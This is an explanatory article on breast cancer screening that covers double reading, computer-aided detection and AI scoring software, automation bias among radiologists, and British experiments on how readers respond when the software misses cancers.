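# Mammography screening with computer aids: what happens when the human reader disengages

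## Screening mammograms, double reading and computer aids

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes offer one at regular intervals to women with no known breast cancer, hoping to find tumours while they are still easy to treat. England invites women every three years from the age of 50 until they turn 71. The Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm invites them every two years from 40 to 74. Since the late 1990s, companies have sold software that analyses mammograms, and programmes use it to help human readers or to take over part of the reading. How well that works depends on the software's accuracy and on what readers do when they see its output.

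### What the reader sees and decides

A standard examination takes two images of each breast, one from above and one at an angle from the side. The reader is a radiologist or, in some countries such as Britain, a specially trained radiographer. Some cancers show as a mass. Others show only as a cluster of tiny calcium specks (microcalcifications), a patch that is denser in one breast than in the other, or architectural distortion, where the tissue seems to pull towards a point with no visible lump. Earlier mammograms help a lot, because a shadow that has looked the same for six years is less worrying than a new one. Many readers grade their suspicion on a standard scale called BI-RADS, where 1 means nothing is wrong and 4 and 5 mean the finding needs a biopsy.

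At this stage, the reader decides whether to send the woman a letter saying that all is well or to recall her, which means more images, often an ultrasound scan and sometimes a needle biopsy. The reader does not yet diagnose cancer. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) put the average time for reading and reporting one examination at 33 to 48 seconds.

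It is also monotonous, because cancer is rare among screened women. English services screened 2.15 million women in 2024/25 and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high as thousands more cancers* (2026). Even most women who are recalled do not have cancer. NHS England's *Record breast screening level* (2025) reported that 68,664 women were sent for further checks the year before, and 16,677 of them, about one in four, had cancer. At seven to nine cancers per 1,000, a reader who reads 5,000 examinations a year will see 35 to 45 from women with cancer, fewer than one a week.

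### A thousand screened women

The European Commission's guideline illustrates the basic measures with 1,000 women, seven of whom have breast cancer. With two readers and a procedure for settling their disagreements, it estimates this outcome:

| | Recalled | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| No cancer | 40 | 953 | 993 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the readers judge suspicious, here six of seven, or 86%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom they clear, here 953 of 993, or 96%. The recall rate is 46 in 1,000, or 4.6%. Simple accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is close to useless here because a reader who cleared everyone without looking at the images would be right 993 times in 1,000. The estimates come from three older studies of film mammograms, so the table is better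 for learning the terms than for judging a modern programme.

The readers cleared one woman in the top row, who does not yet know she has cancer. If a doctor diagnoses it before her next screen is due, it counts as an interval cancer. Programmes watch the number of interval cancers closely because it is their main evidence of missed cancers, but it is an imperfect measure. Some interval cancers were invisible on the mammogram or developed after it, so no reader could have caught them. Some missed cancers grow so slowly that they are found only at the next screen, so they don't count as interval cancers.

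Sensitivity therefore depends on how long one waits for missed cancers to appear. *Detection and interval cancer rates during the transition from screen-film to digital* reports that the Dutch programme detected 5.7 cancers and recalled 17.8 women per 1,000 screens between 2004 and 2011, with 2.2 interval cancers per 1,000 over two years, giving a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 98.8%. American benchmarks in a press release from RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, are 5.8 cancers per 1,000, a sensitivity of 87.4%, a specificity of 92.2% and an abnormal reading in 8.3% of examinations. Part of the gap in sensitivity comes from the length of follow-up. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, point out that the American standard counts cancers that appear within one year, and that a second year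 adds interval cancers to the denominator and lowers the percentage. The difference in recalls is harder to explain, since the American rate was 83 women per 1,000 and the Dutch rate 18, for almost the same number of cancers found.

### Two readers in Europe, one in the United States

Most European programmes use double reading. Two people judge each mammogram, and if they disagree, a third reader decides (arbitration) or the readers discuss it until they agree (consensus). Germany requires two independent radiologists. In Britain the second reader can look up the first reader's decision, as *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes, so the two readings are not always independent. Programmes use double reading because a second person who does not know the first one's verdict will catch some of what the first one overlooked. The European Commission's guideline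 estimates that a single reader would find five of the seven cancers in the table above instead of six.

A national programme with one budget can pay for two readings more easily. PHE Screening, in *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* (2016), says the English programme has the capacity for double reading because it uses radiographers as readers. Posso and colleagues, in *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* (2016), question whether the second reading is worth its cost. They suggest that the benefit may be smaller where radiologists mostly agree anyway, and may be limited to harder situations such as a woman's first screen, when there are no earlier images to compare.

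In the United States one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, two American professors of medicine and radiology whose editorial appears in Healio's *European breast cancer guidelines recommend screening every 2 to 3 years* (2019), trace differences between European and American screening partly to Europe's single-payer health systems and America's "wild-type" system, which each woman has to navigate for herself. They also report that the American false-positive rate is two to three times that of some European countries. The lack of a second reader may not explain the whole difference, because American women often come for screening every year, which leaves fewer new cancers to find at each visit, and because the benchmarks above come from tomosynthesis, a technique that images the breast in slices. Still, with only one reader per mammogram, the United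 States was an obvious market for software that offered a second look, and American practices widely adopted the first generation of it.

### From marks to scores

That first generation, on sale from 1998, was called computer-aided detection, or CAD. It searched for clusters of microcalcifications and for masses, and marked each suspicious pattern on the image with a symbol, called a prompt. CAD did nothing beyond placing prompts, so the reader still had to make the overall assessment of each woman. Its weakness was the number of false prompts, commonly one or more on a normal examination. Even at one false prompt per woman, a reader would have to dismiss nearly a thousand of them in the course of seeing seven cancers, which is good reason to stop taking prompts seriously.

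Current AI support uses deep learning. Developers train the software on large collections of mammograms with known outcomes, and it learns predictive patterns from them, whereas CAD relied on features that engineers had largely specified in advance. The commercial system that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used gives every suspicious spot a score from 0 to 100 and assigns the highest score to the whole examination. A threshold of 40, which an earlier study had set to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist, separates positive from negative examinations. At that threshold the software flagged 15 of 379 healthy women, about 4%. The display also shows prompts with scores as low as 10, so readers see more false marks than they would at a threshold of 40, but they can use the score to judge how seriously to take each one.

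The case score puts the reader in a different position from a CAD mark, which shows where to look. A score of 2 out of 100 amounts to a judgment that the woman is fine, and a reader who disagrees has to contradict that definite judgment.

### Four places for the software

The reader's behaviour depends most on whether they see the computer's output before deciding. Programmes can use any of four basic arrangements or combine them.

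In concurrent use, the marks and scores are on the screen from the start, so the reader sees them before searching the mammogram. If a programme with double reading works this way, both readers see the same output, and a cancer that the software fails to mark is unmarked for both. This reduces the independence that makes a second reading useful.

The marks can also stay hidden until the reader has finished searching. The reader forms an opinion from the unmarked images, then calls up the marks and looks again before making a final decision. Readers were supposed to use CAD this way. The delay ought to protect the reader's own search, but that depends on discipline, since a reader who knows that marks are coming can hurry through the first look.

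In triage, the software scores each examination before any person opens it, and the programme sends low scores to one reader and high scores to two. Programmes can choose whether readers see the score before deciding. Hiding it may make little difference, because a reader working through the high-risk pile can tell which pile it is. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues gave radiologists 758 examinations, half of them from women with cancer, without disclosing the proportion and, in the first session, without any AI. After double reading and consensus, the radiologists recalled 81% of the women with cancer, compared with 61% for the radiologists who had originally screened the same women. Specificity was 67%, down from 98% in the original screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues suggest that the readers gradually noticed how much cancer there was and lowered their threshold for recall. That is plausible, though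 these were different radiologists, they had no earlier images to compare, and their decisions did not determine whether any woman was actually recalled.

Lastly, the software can count as a separate reader, either replacing one of the two humans or joining them as a third. The humans read without seeing its result, and disagreements go to arbitration or consensus. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without access to the AI result. A case with an AI risk score of 10 went to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had seen anything wrong. The people at the meeting saw the AI result and could overrule it.

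The phrase "second reader" has several meanings, which describe very different safeguards. In a British or Dutch paper it usually means the second human. In the CAD literature it often means software that shows its marks to a single human after that person has searched the images. In RSNA's *AI as a second reader in mammography*, it covers software that serves as an additional "pair of eyes" or replaces one of the two humans. Software that counts as a separate reader can force a discussion, whereas a radiologist using CAD is still the only reader. The CAD software cannot recall anyone, and a mark the radiologist dismisses has no further effect.

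As of July 2026, the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest using AI to support two human readers, but suggest against replacing double reading with one AI-supported reader. The guideline panel rates the certainty of the evidence for both recommendations as very low. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Oncological prevention* reports that a new Italian guideline goes further and suggests that not every screening mammogram needs two radiologists.

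### Searching less and deferring

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion, or the absence of one, despite contrary evidence. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence, perhaps also handing over responsibility for the decision. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. They also describe a related problem, automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, or when they are at the end of a shift.

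A reader can disengage by searching less than in an unaided reading, or by searching properly and then deferring to the software. Suppose that a mammogram shows a faint distortion and the software has marked nothing. One reader glances over the unmarked images and never looks at the spot. Another looks straight at it and feels uneasy, but notices the low score and lets it go. Both women get the same reassuring letter, so a count of missed cancers does not distinguish the two failures, though they may need different remedies. Hiding the marks until the reader has searched might help the first reader, but it would not obviously help the second, who had already found the distortion.

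The errors also come in two kinds. In an error of omission, the software marks nothing and the reader misses a cancer they would otherwise have acted on. In an error of commission, the reader follows a wrong mark, which usually leads to an unnecessary recall.

In the second session, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had the same radiologists read the same 758 examinations again after six weeks, with the AI output visible from the start. The individual readers changed 168 verdicts from suspicious to clear and only six from clear to suspicious. Of the 168 changes, 111 were right and 57 concerned women who did have cancer. One of the six was wrong. Omission was by far the most common error, but the set-up favoured it because the threshold suited ordinary screening and readers who were calling a third of healthy women suspicious had far more room to change verdicts to clear than to suspicious. Some of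 the 168 verdicts would probably have changed on a second reading even without AI.

The study has hints of both forms of disengagement. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, as one would expect if readers searched less. They mostly dropped findings they had graded 3, the lowest suspicious grade, and rarely those graded 4 or 5, which looks more like deferring in doubtful cases. But they had seen these images before, which may have made them faster, and reading times don't show where they looked.

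Ordinary screening gives a reader little chance to learn when the software fails. At its threshold, the AI system in this study missed 118 of 379 cancers, or 31%. With seven cancers per 1,000 women, that is about two missed prompts per 1,000 examinations, or eleven a year for a reader who handles 5,000. Nothing alerts the reader at the time, and they may learn of the miss a year or two later, if at all. Researchers studying how people respond to missed prompts have therefore mostly built enriched test sets, with far more cancers or software errors than a clinic would see. The jump from 61% to 81% sensitivity suggests that enrichment alone can change how people read.

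## Two human readers: when the second reading finds more cancers

A second reader improves sensitivity only by finding cancers that the first reader missed. Let s be the first reader's sensitivity, and let q be the chance that the second reader finds a cancer the first one missed. The first reader misses a share 1 − s of the cancers and the second finds a share q of those, so the sensitivity of the pair is

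s + (1 − s)q

If the first reader finds 75% of cancers and q is 0.40, the pair finds 85%. If q is 0.05, the pair finds 76%, so the second reading finds only about one more cancer in every hundred. The formula does not include the second reader's overall sensitivity. A mediocre second reader who is good at spotting faint distortions may add a good deal if the first reader tends to miss them, but even an excellent one adds nothing if both readers overlook the same cancers.

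The formula assumes that the programme recalls every woman with cancer whom either reader flags. Programmes with arbitration don't automatically recall all these women, so they can miss some of the cancers that the second reader found.

### How much second readers find

CO-OPS, a randomised trial at 46 English screening centres between 2012 and 2014, tested the order in which second readers work through their mammograms. Researchers have since used its records to study other things. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the readings of 1.12 million women from the trial. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 examinations in the southern Netherlands, where the programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. Both teams also counted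 interval cancers, over three years in England and about two in the Netherlands, and their counts give rough values for s and q:

| | England | Southern Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 11,860 | 866 |
| First reader found | 8,783 | 616 |
| Second reader added | 873 | 82 |
| Remaining cancers | 2,204 | 168 |
| s | 74% | 71% |
| q | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity of the pair | 81% | 81% |

So q is around 0.3 in both countries. It must be higher for cancers that were visible on the mammogram, because the remaining cancers include some that nobody could have seen. The English figures also come after arbitration, so a cancer that the second reader flagged and the arbitrators dismissed counts as a miss.

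The value of q depends on who reads second. In the English data, the second reader found 873 cancers that the first had missed, while the first found only 313 that the second had missed. Cooper and colleagues suspect that senior staff more often take the second reading. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* compares 28 pairings of eight radiologists. Double reading with consensus raised their average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%, which implies a q of only 0.13. Two specialised breast radiologists accounted for 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader found. Double reading may also add little when both readers are already very good. Diagnostic Imaging reported that experienced breast specialists at Massachusetts General Hospital found 2.5% more cancers when they double read.

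The extra cancers tend to be smaller and lower in grade than the rest. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, examined the CO-OPS records of 805,206 women and found that the second reader alone detected 627 of 7,055 cancers, or 8.9%. Of these, 30.5% were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, compared with 22.0% of the others. The invasive ones averaged 14.2 mm across, compared with 16.7 mm for the others, and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Coolen and colleagues likewise found that 59% of the second reader's invasive cancers had the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first reader's. These may be dangerous tumours caught early, but some might never have harmed the woman, and finding those is overdiagnosis. The detection figures can't separate the two, so finding 10% more cancers doesn't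 necessarily improve women's health by 10%.

The value of s may also be too low, because every first reader in these studies knew that somebody else would look at the same images. Coolen and colleagues concede that their radiologists might read differently without a second reader. If readers are more careful when they work alone, the tables overstate what the second reading adds. Taking less care because someone else will also read the images would be a form of disengagement with no computer involved, and no one can detect it by comparing the two readers within a double-reading programme.

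### Shared difficulty

English second readers flagged 79% of all the cancers in the table, but only 28% of those the first readers had missed. If the two readers' errors had been independent, the second figure would also have been 79%. The cancers that one reader misses are mostly hard to detect, so the next reader tends to miss them too.

Suppose two readers each miss 25% of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same cancer 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. Now suppose instead that half of all cancers are so obvious that neither reader ever misses them, and that each reader independently has a 50% chance of missing each of the others. Each reader still misses 25% of cancers overall, but both miss a quarter of the harder half, which is 12.5% of all cancers. This is twice as many as before, and q, the share of the first reader's misses that the second reader catches, falls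 from 0.75 to 0.50.

More generally, let p be the chance that a reader misses a particular cancer. If two readers have the same p for each cancer and judge separately, the share of cancers they both miss is the average of p², which equals the square of the average p plus the variance of p. In the example, both terms are 0.0625. The variance is larger when cancers differ more in difficulty. If the readers find different cancers hard, the covariance of their miss chances replaces the variance. The covariance can be negative if one reader is strong where the other is weak, and the pair then misses fewer cancers than if their misses were independent.

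The best argument for using a computer as the second reader is that it might miss different cancers from a radiologist, since it processes images differently from a person. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treated the reader and the software as a single system whose reliability depends on how different their failures are. That advantage shrinks if readers look less carefully at areas the software has not marked.

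Results also vary between pairs of human readers. *Double-reading mammograms may not be better* (1997) describes a study in which pairs of radiologists read 79 mammograms. On average, pairing raised the true-positive rate by 8% to 14% and the false-positive rate by 4% to 10%, but in some pairs false positives rose considerably more than true positives. With only 79 examinations, chance may explain part of the variation between pairs.

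### Whether readers tire together

Fatigue could also lead both readers to miss the same cancers. In England, readers work through batches of mammograms, typically from about 35 women, and both readers usually take them in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both will be tired when they reach the same women at the end. Reversing the second reader's order would then give every woman at least one fresh reader.

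The CO-OPS trial tested this idea. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues report on 1,194,147 women and 360 readers, with each batch randomly assigned to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. Reversing the order made almost no difference. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and they disagreed on 3.43% and 3.48% of women, respectively. The trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about four cancers per 10,000 women, so if readers do tire within a batch of this size, they miss few cancers as a result.

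Many readers continue past one batch. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same records to follow readers through up to 200 examinations without a 20-minute break. Average reading time fell from 74 to 55 seconds and the recall rate from 4.66% to 3.24%. The researchers found no significant fall in cancer detection or sensitivity, and conclude that readers should have uninterrupted sessions of whatever length they choose.

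The evidence for this is good for short sessions and weaker for long ones. The estimated odds ratio for detecting cancer was 0.998 for every five further examinations, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. If that ratio compounds steadily over 200 examinations, or 40 such steps, the odds fall by about 8%, and the lower end of the interval corresponds to a fall of about 21%. In Norwegian data that the same paper discusses, radiologists found 5% fewer cancers over the first 100 examinations of a session and had 19% fewer false positives. The Norwegian analysis left out interval cancers and could not measure sensitivity.

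Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers become less willing to recall women as a session goes on, while their ability to tell cancer from healthy tissue stays about the same. Whether they miss more cancers as a result depends on how readily they recalled women at the start. The English readers sped up by a quarter with no detectable loss, so the faster reading that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw with AI is weak evidence that their readers had stopped searching properly.

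### What arbitration saves and loses

Without arbitration, a second reader always adds recalls. In the Dutch study, second readers recalled a further 612 women, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer, compared with 21% of the women the first reader recalled. The overall recall rate rose from 3.0% to 3.6%.

In England, arbitration removes more recalls than the second reader adds. In *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, first readers alone would have recalled 4.76% of women and the two readers together flagged 6.19%, but after arbitration the programme recalled 4.08%. On these figures, double reading finds more cancers than one reader and sends fewer women for tests. The comparison is slightly unfair to single reading, because a first reader who knows that arbitrators will check doubtful cases can flag them more freely, and might flag fewer when working alone.

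Arbitration also puts the first reader's finds at risk. Suppose that two equally good readers disagree about some of the cancers, and that arbitration keeps a share a of those. The sensitivity of the whole arrangement is then

s + (1 − s)q(2a − 1)

With s = 0.75 and q = 0.40, both readers flag 65% of the cancers, and each flags another 10% that the other misses. The programme finds 85% if arbitrators keep all the disputed cancers, and 83% if they keep nine in ten. If they keep half, it finds 75%, the same as one reader alone, and if they keep fewer than half, it finds fewer cancers than one reader would.

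Real arbitrators keep far more than half of the disputed cancers. *Screening-detected breast cancers* (2009) covers just over a million screens in Norway, where a consensus meeting discussed every examination that either radiologist had found at all suspicious. The programme found 5,611 cancers, 1,326 of them through disputed examinations. The meetings dismissed 40,312 screens, 117 of which were followed by an interval cancer. If all 117 were disputed cancers, the meetings kept about 92% of the disputed cancers. The true share could be lower, because the 117 exclude dismissed cancers that surfaced only at the next screen. It could also be higher, if some of the 117 developed after the dismissed screen.

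A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, found a larger drop in sensitivity. The screening programme had recalled every disputed case, and the study asked third readers to rule on those cases afterwards. When the second reader had not known the first one's verdict, arbitration would have cut recalls from 3.3% to 2.2% of women but lowered sensitivity from 83% to 76%. The third readers knew that their rulings would not affect any patient, which may have made them quicker to dismiss cases. Still, the seven-point drop is about as large as the gain from a typical second reader.

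The English *Arbitration guidance*, which is based on expert opinion, recommends arbitrators with different skills from ordinary readers, above all the ability to decide with good specificity. That makes sense when most disputed cases are harmless. But it also means that a faint cancer noticed by only one reader leads to recall only if an arbitrator chosen partly for avoiding false alarms agrees. If AI replaces the second reader, the same will be true of a cancer that only the AI system noticed.

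### Knowing the first reader's verdict

In blinded double reading, the second reader cannot see the first reader's decision. The English software can hide it by showing "Entered" in its place. In Cooper and colleagues' data, second readers were blinded for only 34% of women.

Knowing that the first reader wanted to recall a woman made the second reader more likely to recall her too. Cooper and colleagues estimate that, for women at their first screen, the second reader agreed with a recall 74.7% of the time when they could see the first reader's verdict and 69.8% when they could not. This matters because women recalled by both readers usually bypass arbitration. After arbitration, programmes recalled 4.16% of women with unblinded reading and 3.96% with blinded reading. Of the women recalled, 20.6% had cancer with unblinded reading and 22.1% with blinded reading.

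The English second readers do not seem to have relaxed when they saw that the first reader had cleared a woman. Among women cleared by the first reader at their first screen, second readers recalled 2.32% when unblinded and 2.33% when blinded. This comparison is the most relevant to computer aids, because a colleague's "clear" is the nearest human equivalent of software that marks nothing. Sensitivity was also practically the same, at 82.6% unblinded and 82.4% blinded.

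Centres mostly chose one way of reading, so these comparisons may partly reflect differences between centres. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, 5.09% against 5.35%, and they could not have copied the second reader's decision because they made theirs first. An analysis of six centres that used both methods gave a similar result for recalls, which somewhat reduces this concern, but those centres did not assign the method at random either.

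Unlike the English evidence, the Dutch evidence suggests that blinding the second reader improves sensitivity. Where the programme recalled every disputed case, Klompenhouwer and colleagues found a sensitivity of 83.1% with blinded reading and 75.5% without it, and 1.5 against 2.1 interval cancers per 1,000 screens. Unblinded second readers apparently did dismiss some cancers after a colleague had cleared them. One possible reason is that disagreeing had more serious consequences in the Dutch programme. An English reader who disagrees with a "clear" sends the case to arbitration, whereas a Dutch reader sent the woman to hospital on their own judgment. Neither study tested this explanation. *Double reading in breast cancer screening* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2020) groups studies by the type of double reading they examined, which is necessary because results can differ between programmes,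 as they did between England and the Netherlands.

### A second person or CAD

Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, pooled 17 studies of double reading and ten of CAD, each with a single reader as the comparison. They expressed the effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no change:

| | Cancer detection (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
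|---|---|---|
| Double reading with arbitration | 1.02 to 1.15 | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Single reader with CAD | 0.96 to 1.13 | 1.09 to 1.12 |

Taylor and Potts prefer double reading with arbitration. The recall figures strongly support this preference, although the individual studies varied a lot. The detection figures are less decisive because the two intervals overlap almost completely. Double reading has a demonstrated benefit and CAD does not, but this does not show that a second person finds more cancers than CAD. Most of these studies also compared one method with a single reader rather than with the other method.

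Georgian-Smith, Moore and colleagues (2007), in *Blinded Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection with Human Second Reading in Screening Mammography*, compared CAD with a second human reader on the same 6,381 mammograms. A radiologist read each one alone and then again with CAD. A different radiologist, who knew the first one's findings but not the CAD marks, looked for anything the first had overlooked. Yee (2007), in *CAD vs. radiologist second reads*, gives the counts. The first reading led to 475 recalls and found 13 cancers. With CAD, the same radiologist recalled 30 more women, none of whom had cancer. The second radiologist recalled 34 more, two of whom had cancer. Three further cancers were found within a year.

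That makes 18 cancers, of which the first radiologist missed five. The second radiologist found two of these, a q of 0.40, and the first radiologist with CAD found none. The software had marked both of the cancers the second radiologist found. It had also marked at least one of the three that nobody recalled, a growing density at the site of an old operation in a 76-year-old woman. The first radiologist therefore dismissed at least three correct prompts.

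For CAD, q is the chance that the software marks a cancer the reader missed, multiplied by the chance that the reader accepts the mark. Here the first probability was at least three in five and the second was zero. A second radiologist searches the mammogram again and also judges what they find. Of the 63 extra women the two methods recalled, only one was recalled by both.

A difference of two cancers to none is very thin evidence and was not statistically significant. Georgian-Smith and colleagues estimated that a conclusive comparison would need more than 24,000 examinations. A British randomised trial, which NEJM Clinician summarised, compared one reader using CAD with two readers in 28,204 women.

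### A break-even rule for prompts

The formula for two readers assumes that the second reader cannot make the first one worse. This is reasonable if the first reader finishes before anyone else looks, but not if a tool shows prompts while the reader is still searching. Prompts may help the reader find some cancers, but when the tool fails to mark a cancer, the reader may be more likely to miss it.

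Suppose that the tool marks a share m of all cancers. On those, it raises the reader's sensitivity by G compared with unaided reading. On the remaining share, 1 − m, it lowers sensitivity by L. The net change is

mG − (1 − m)L

and the tool helps only if G is greater than L(1 − m)/m.

Suppose, for example, that L = 0.30, so readers find 30 percentage points fewer of the unmarked cancers than they would unaided. If the tool marks 90% of cancers, G must exceed about 0.03. If it marks a third, G must exceed 0.60, which is more than most readers could gain. A reader who would find 75% of the marked cancers unaided can gain at most 25 points on them, so the tool would have to mark at least 55% of cancers to break even. In practice it would have to mark more, because the cancers that software marks are often ones the reader would have found anyway.

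The rule also explains how an experiment and a clinic can get opposite results and both be right. Suppose G is 0.05 and L is 0.30 in both. In a clinic where the tool marks 90% of cancers, sensitivity rises by 1.5 points. In an enriched test set where it marks a third of them, sensitivity falls by 18 points. The experiment can still give a useful estimate of L, but its overall result is a poor guide to the clinic's until someone recalculates it with the clinic's m.

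Even L may not carry over to a better tool. If automation complacency is worst with reliable tools, L grows as m grows, and a better tool gains less than the formula gives with L fixed.

A tool can also harm some patients when the net change is zero. With m = 0.9 and L = 0.30, readers using a tool at break-even miss three of every hundred cancers that they would have found unaided, and find three in other women that they would have missed. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe this as a trade-off between gain for some patients and damage for others.

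The rule covers only the seven or so women in a thousand who have cancer, so false recalls have to be considered separately. For the other 993, a false prompt can turn a correct "clear" into a recall, while the absence of a prompt may lead the reader to drop an unnecessary one. The same deference that makes a reader miss an unmarked cancer therefore spares some healthy women a false alarm. If a tool raises sensitivity by five percentage points, readers find about one more cancer in every 3,000 women. If it also raises recalls among healthy women by one percentage point, the programme recalls about 28 more healthy women for each extra cancer found, compared with between six and seven for the Dutch second readers.

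## British experiments with software that missed cancers, 2004 to 2013

Applying the break-even rule requires knowing how much a reader gains on the cancers the software marks and how much they lose on the ones it misses. Comparing readers' average results with and without CAD gives neither figure, because gains and losses can cancel out. A group of psychologists and reliability engineers at City University in London suspected this had happened in a British trial and spent several years trying to separate the two effects.

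### A trial with no average effect

Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, tested the R2 ImageChecker, then the leading CAD product, for possible use in the British screening programme. Thirty radiologists, 15 radiographers and five breast clinicians from five English centres read 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. Screening had detected 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers that a panel of radiologists, looking back at the images, thought the original readers should have caught.

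Every reader judged every mammogram twice, once with CAD and once unaided, in random order and at least a week apart. In the CAD session, they had the films on a viewer and a paper printout of the prompts. They were told to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the printout. In an earlier evaluation, the software had placed an average of about two prompts per mammogram.

CAD made no significant difference. The 95% interval for sensitivity was 76% to 80% both with and without CAD, and specificity was almost unchanged. Taylor and colleagues then ran a second study designed to favour CAD. All 44 of its cancers had previously been missed by a film reader, and the researchers favoured those that CAD had marked. Sensitivity among 35 readers rose from 78% to 81% with CAD, with an interval for the difference of −0.3 to 6.4 percentage points. Taylor and colleagues blame the lack of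 a significant benefit on the many false prompts, the software's poor detection of subtle cancers, and the fact that prompts don't help readers decide what a suspicious spot is.

The simplest explanation would be that readers ignored the prompts. The City group wanted to know how often a reader fails when the software has failed. The trial provided little evidence on this because CAD had missed only about 15 of the trial's 60 cancers, so the group built a set of mammograms with more CAD failures.

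### Sixty mammograms, twenty missed cancers

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) used 60 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. CAD had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. It had placed prompts only in the wrong area on 11 of those 20 mammograms and no prompts on the other nine. The manufacturer supplied the images from the collection it used to train the software.

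To keep the readers from noticing a change, the researchers made the new set the same size as each of the three sets in the original trial and added only a few more cancers. CAD had correctly marked ten of the cancers, compared with 11 to 13 in each earlier set. It was harder to disguise the increase in mammograms without any prompts, from about ten to 27.

Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set once, with CAD. The disguise seems to have worked on at least some of them. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found the prompts more useful than in the trial because fewer were distracting.

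These 20 readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, whereas readers using CAD in the trial had recalled 76%. The new cancers might have been harder to detect. Alberdi and colleagues had not planned a comparison with unaided reading, but because the figure was so low, they recruited 19 other readers to judge the same 60 mammograms without CAD. The table gives the share of correct decisions in each group, meaning that readers recalled women with cancer and did not recall the others.

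| | With CAD (20 readers) | Unaided (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |
| 9 cancers, no prompts on the images | 21% | 46% |
| 11 cancers, prompts only in the wrong area | 53% | 66% |
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 18 normal mammograms, no prompts | 94% | 88% |
| 12 normal mammograms with prompts | 92% | 87% |

The largest gap, 25 percentage points, is on the cancers without any prompts. Two of the women with these cancers were not recalled by any of the 20 readers with CAD, but six of the 19 unaided readers recalled one of them and four recalled the other.

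Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. Six senior members of the unaided group acted as judges and looked at all 30 again, knowing where each cancer was. For several cancers, judges reported finding nothing even with a magnifying glass. Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram, four of them without prompts and two with prompts in the wrong area. Without these six, sensitivity was 61% with CAD and 73% unaided. For the five remaining cancers without prompts, it was 33% with CAD and 54% unaided. Both differences were still statistically significant.

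I am not sure "invisible" is the right word for all six, because the published percentages imply that the unaided group recalled these women nearly half the time and the CAD group less than a fifth.

The unaided readers recalled only about one in eight of the women without cancer, so a general habit of recalling people does not explain why they recalled the women with cancer. Perhaps some readers saw the cancers, or perhaps they recalled the women because of something harmless elsewhere in the image, which would still count as a correct decision. Most of the judges rated five of the six mammograms as technically poor, and poor images can look suspicious where there is no cancer.

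### Whether the missing prompts caused the gap

The two groups consisted of different readers, whom the researchers could not assign at random because they had decided on a comparison only after seeing the first results. Twelve of the 20 readers with CAD were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. All 20 readers with CAD had taken part in the original trial, compared with 11 of the 19 without. Alberdi and colleagues describe the groups as equivalent in experience and qualifications, and the extra radiologists should, if anything, have helped the CAD group. But individual readers varied a lot, with sensitivity in the unaided group alone ranging from 50% to 87%.

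The cancers that the software marked correctly can be used to check whether the groups were alike. Readers using CAD should have found at least as many of these cancers as the unaided readers, but they found 81% and the unaided readers found 90%. The difference was not statistically significant. The readers with CAD also recalled fewer healthy women, whether or not the images had prompts. A group that was simply more reluctant to recall anyone would produce much the same pattern.

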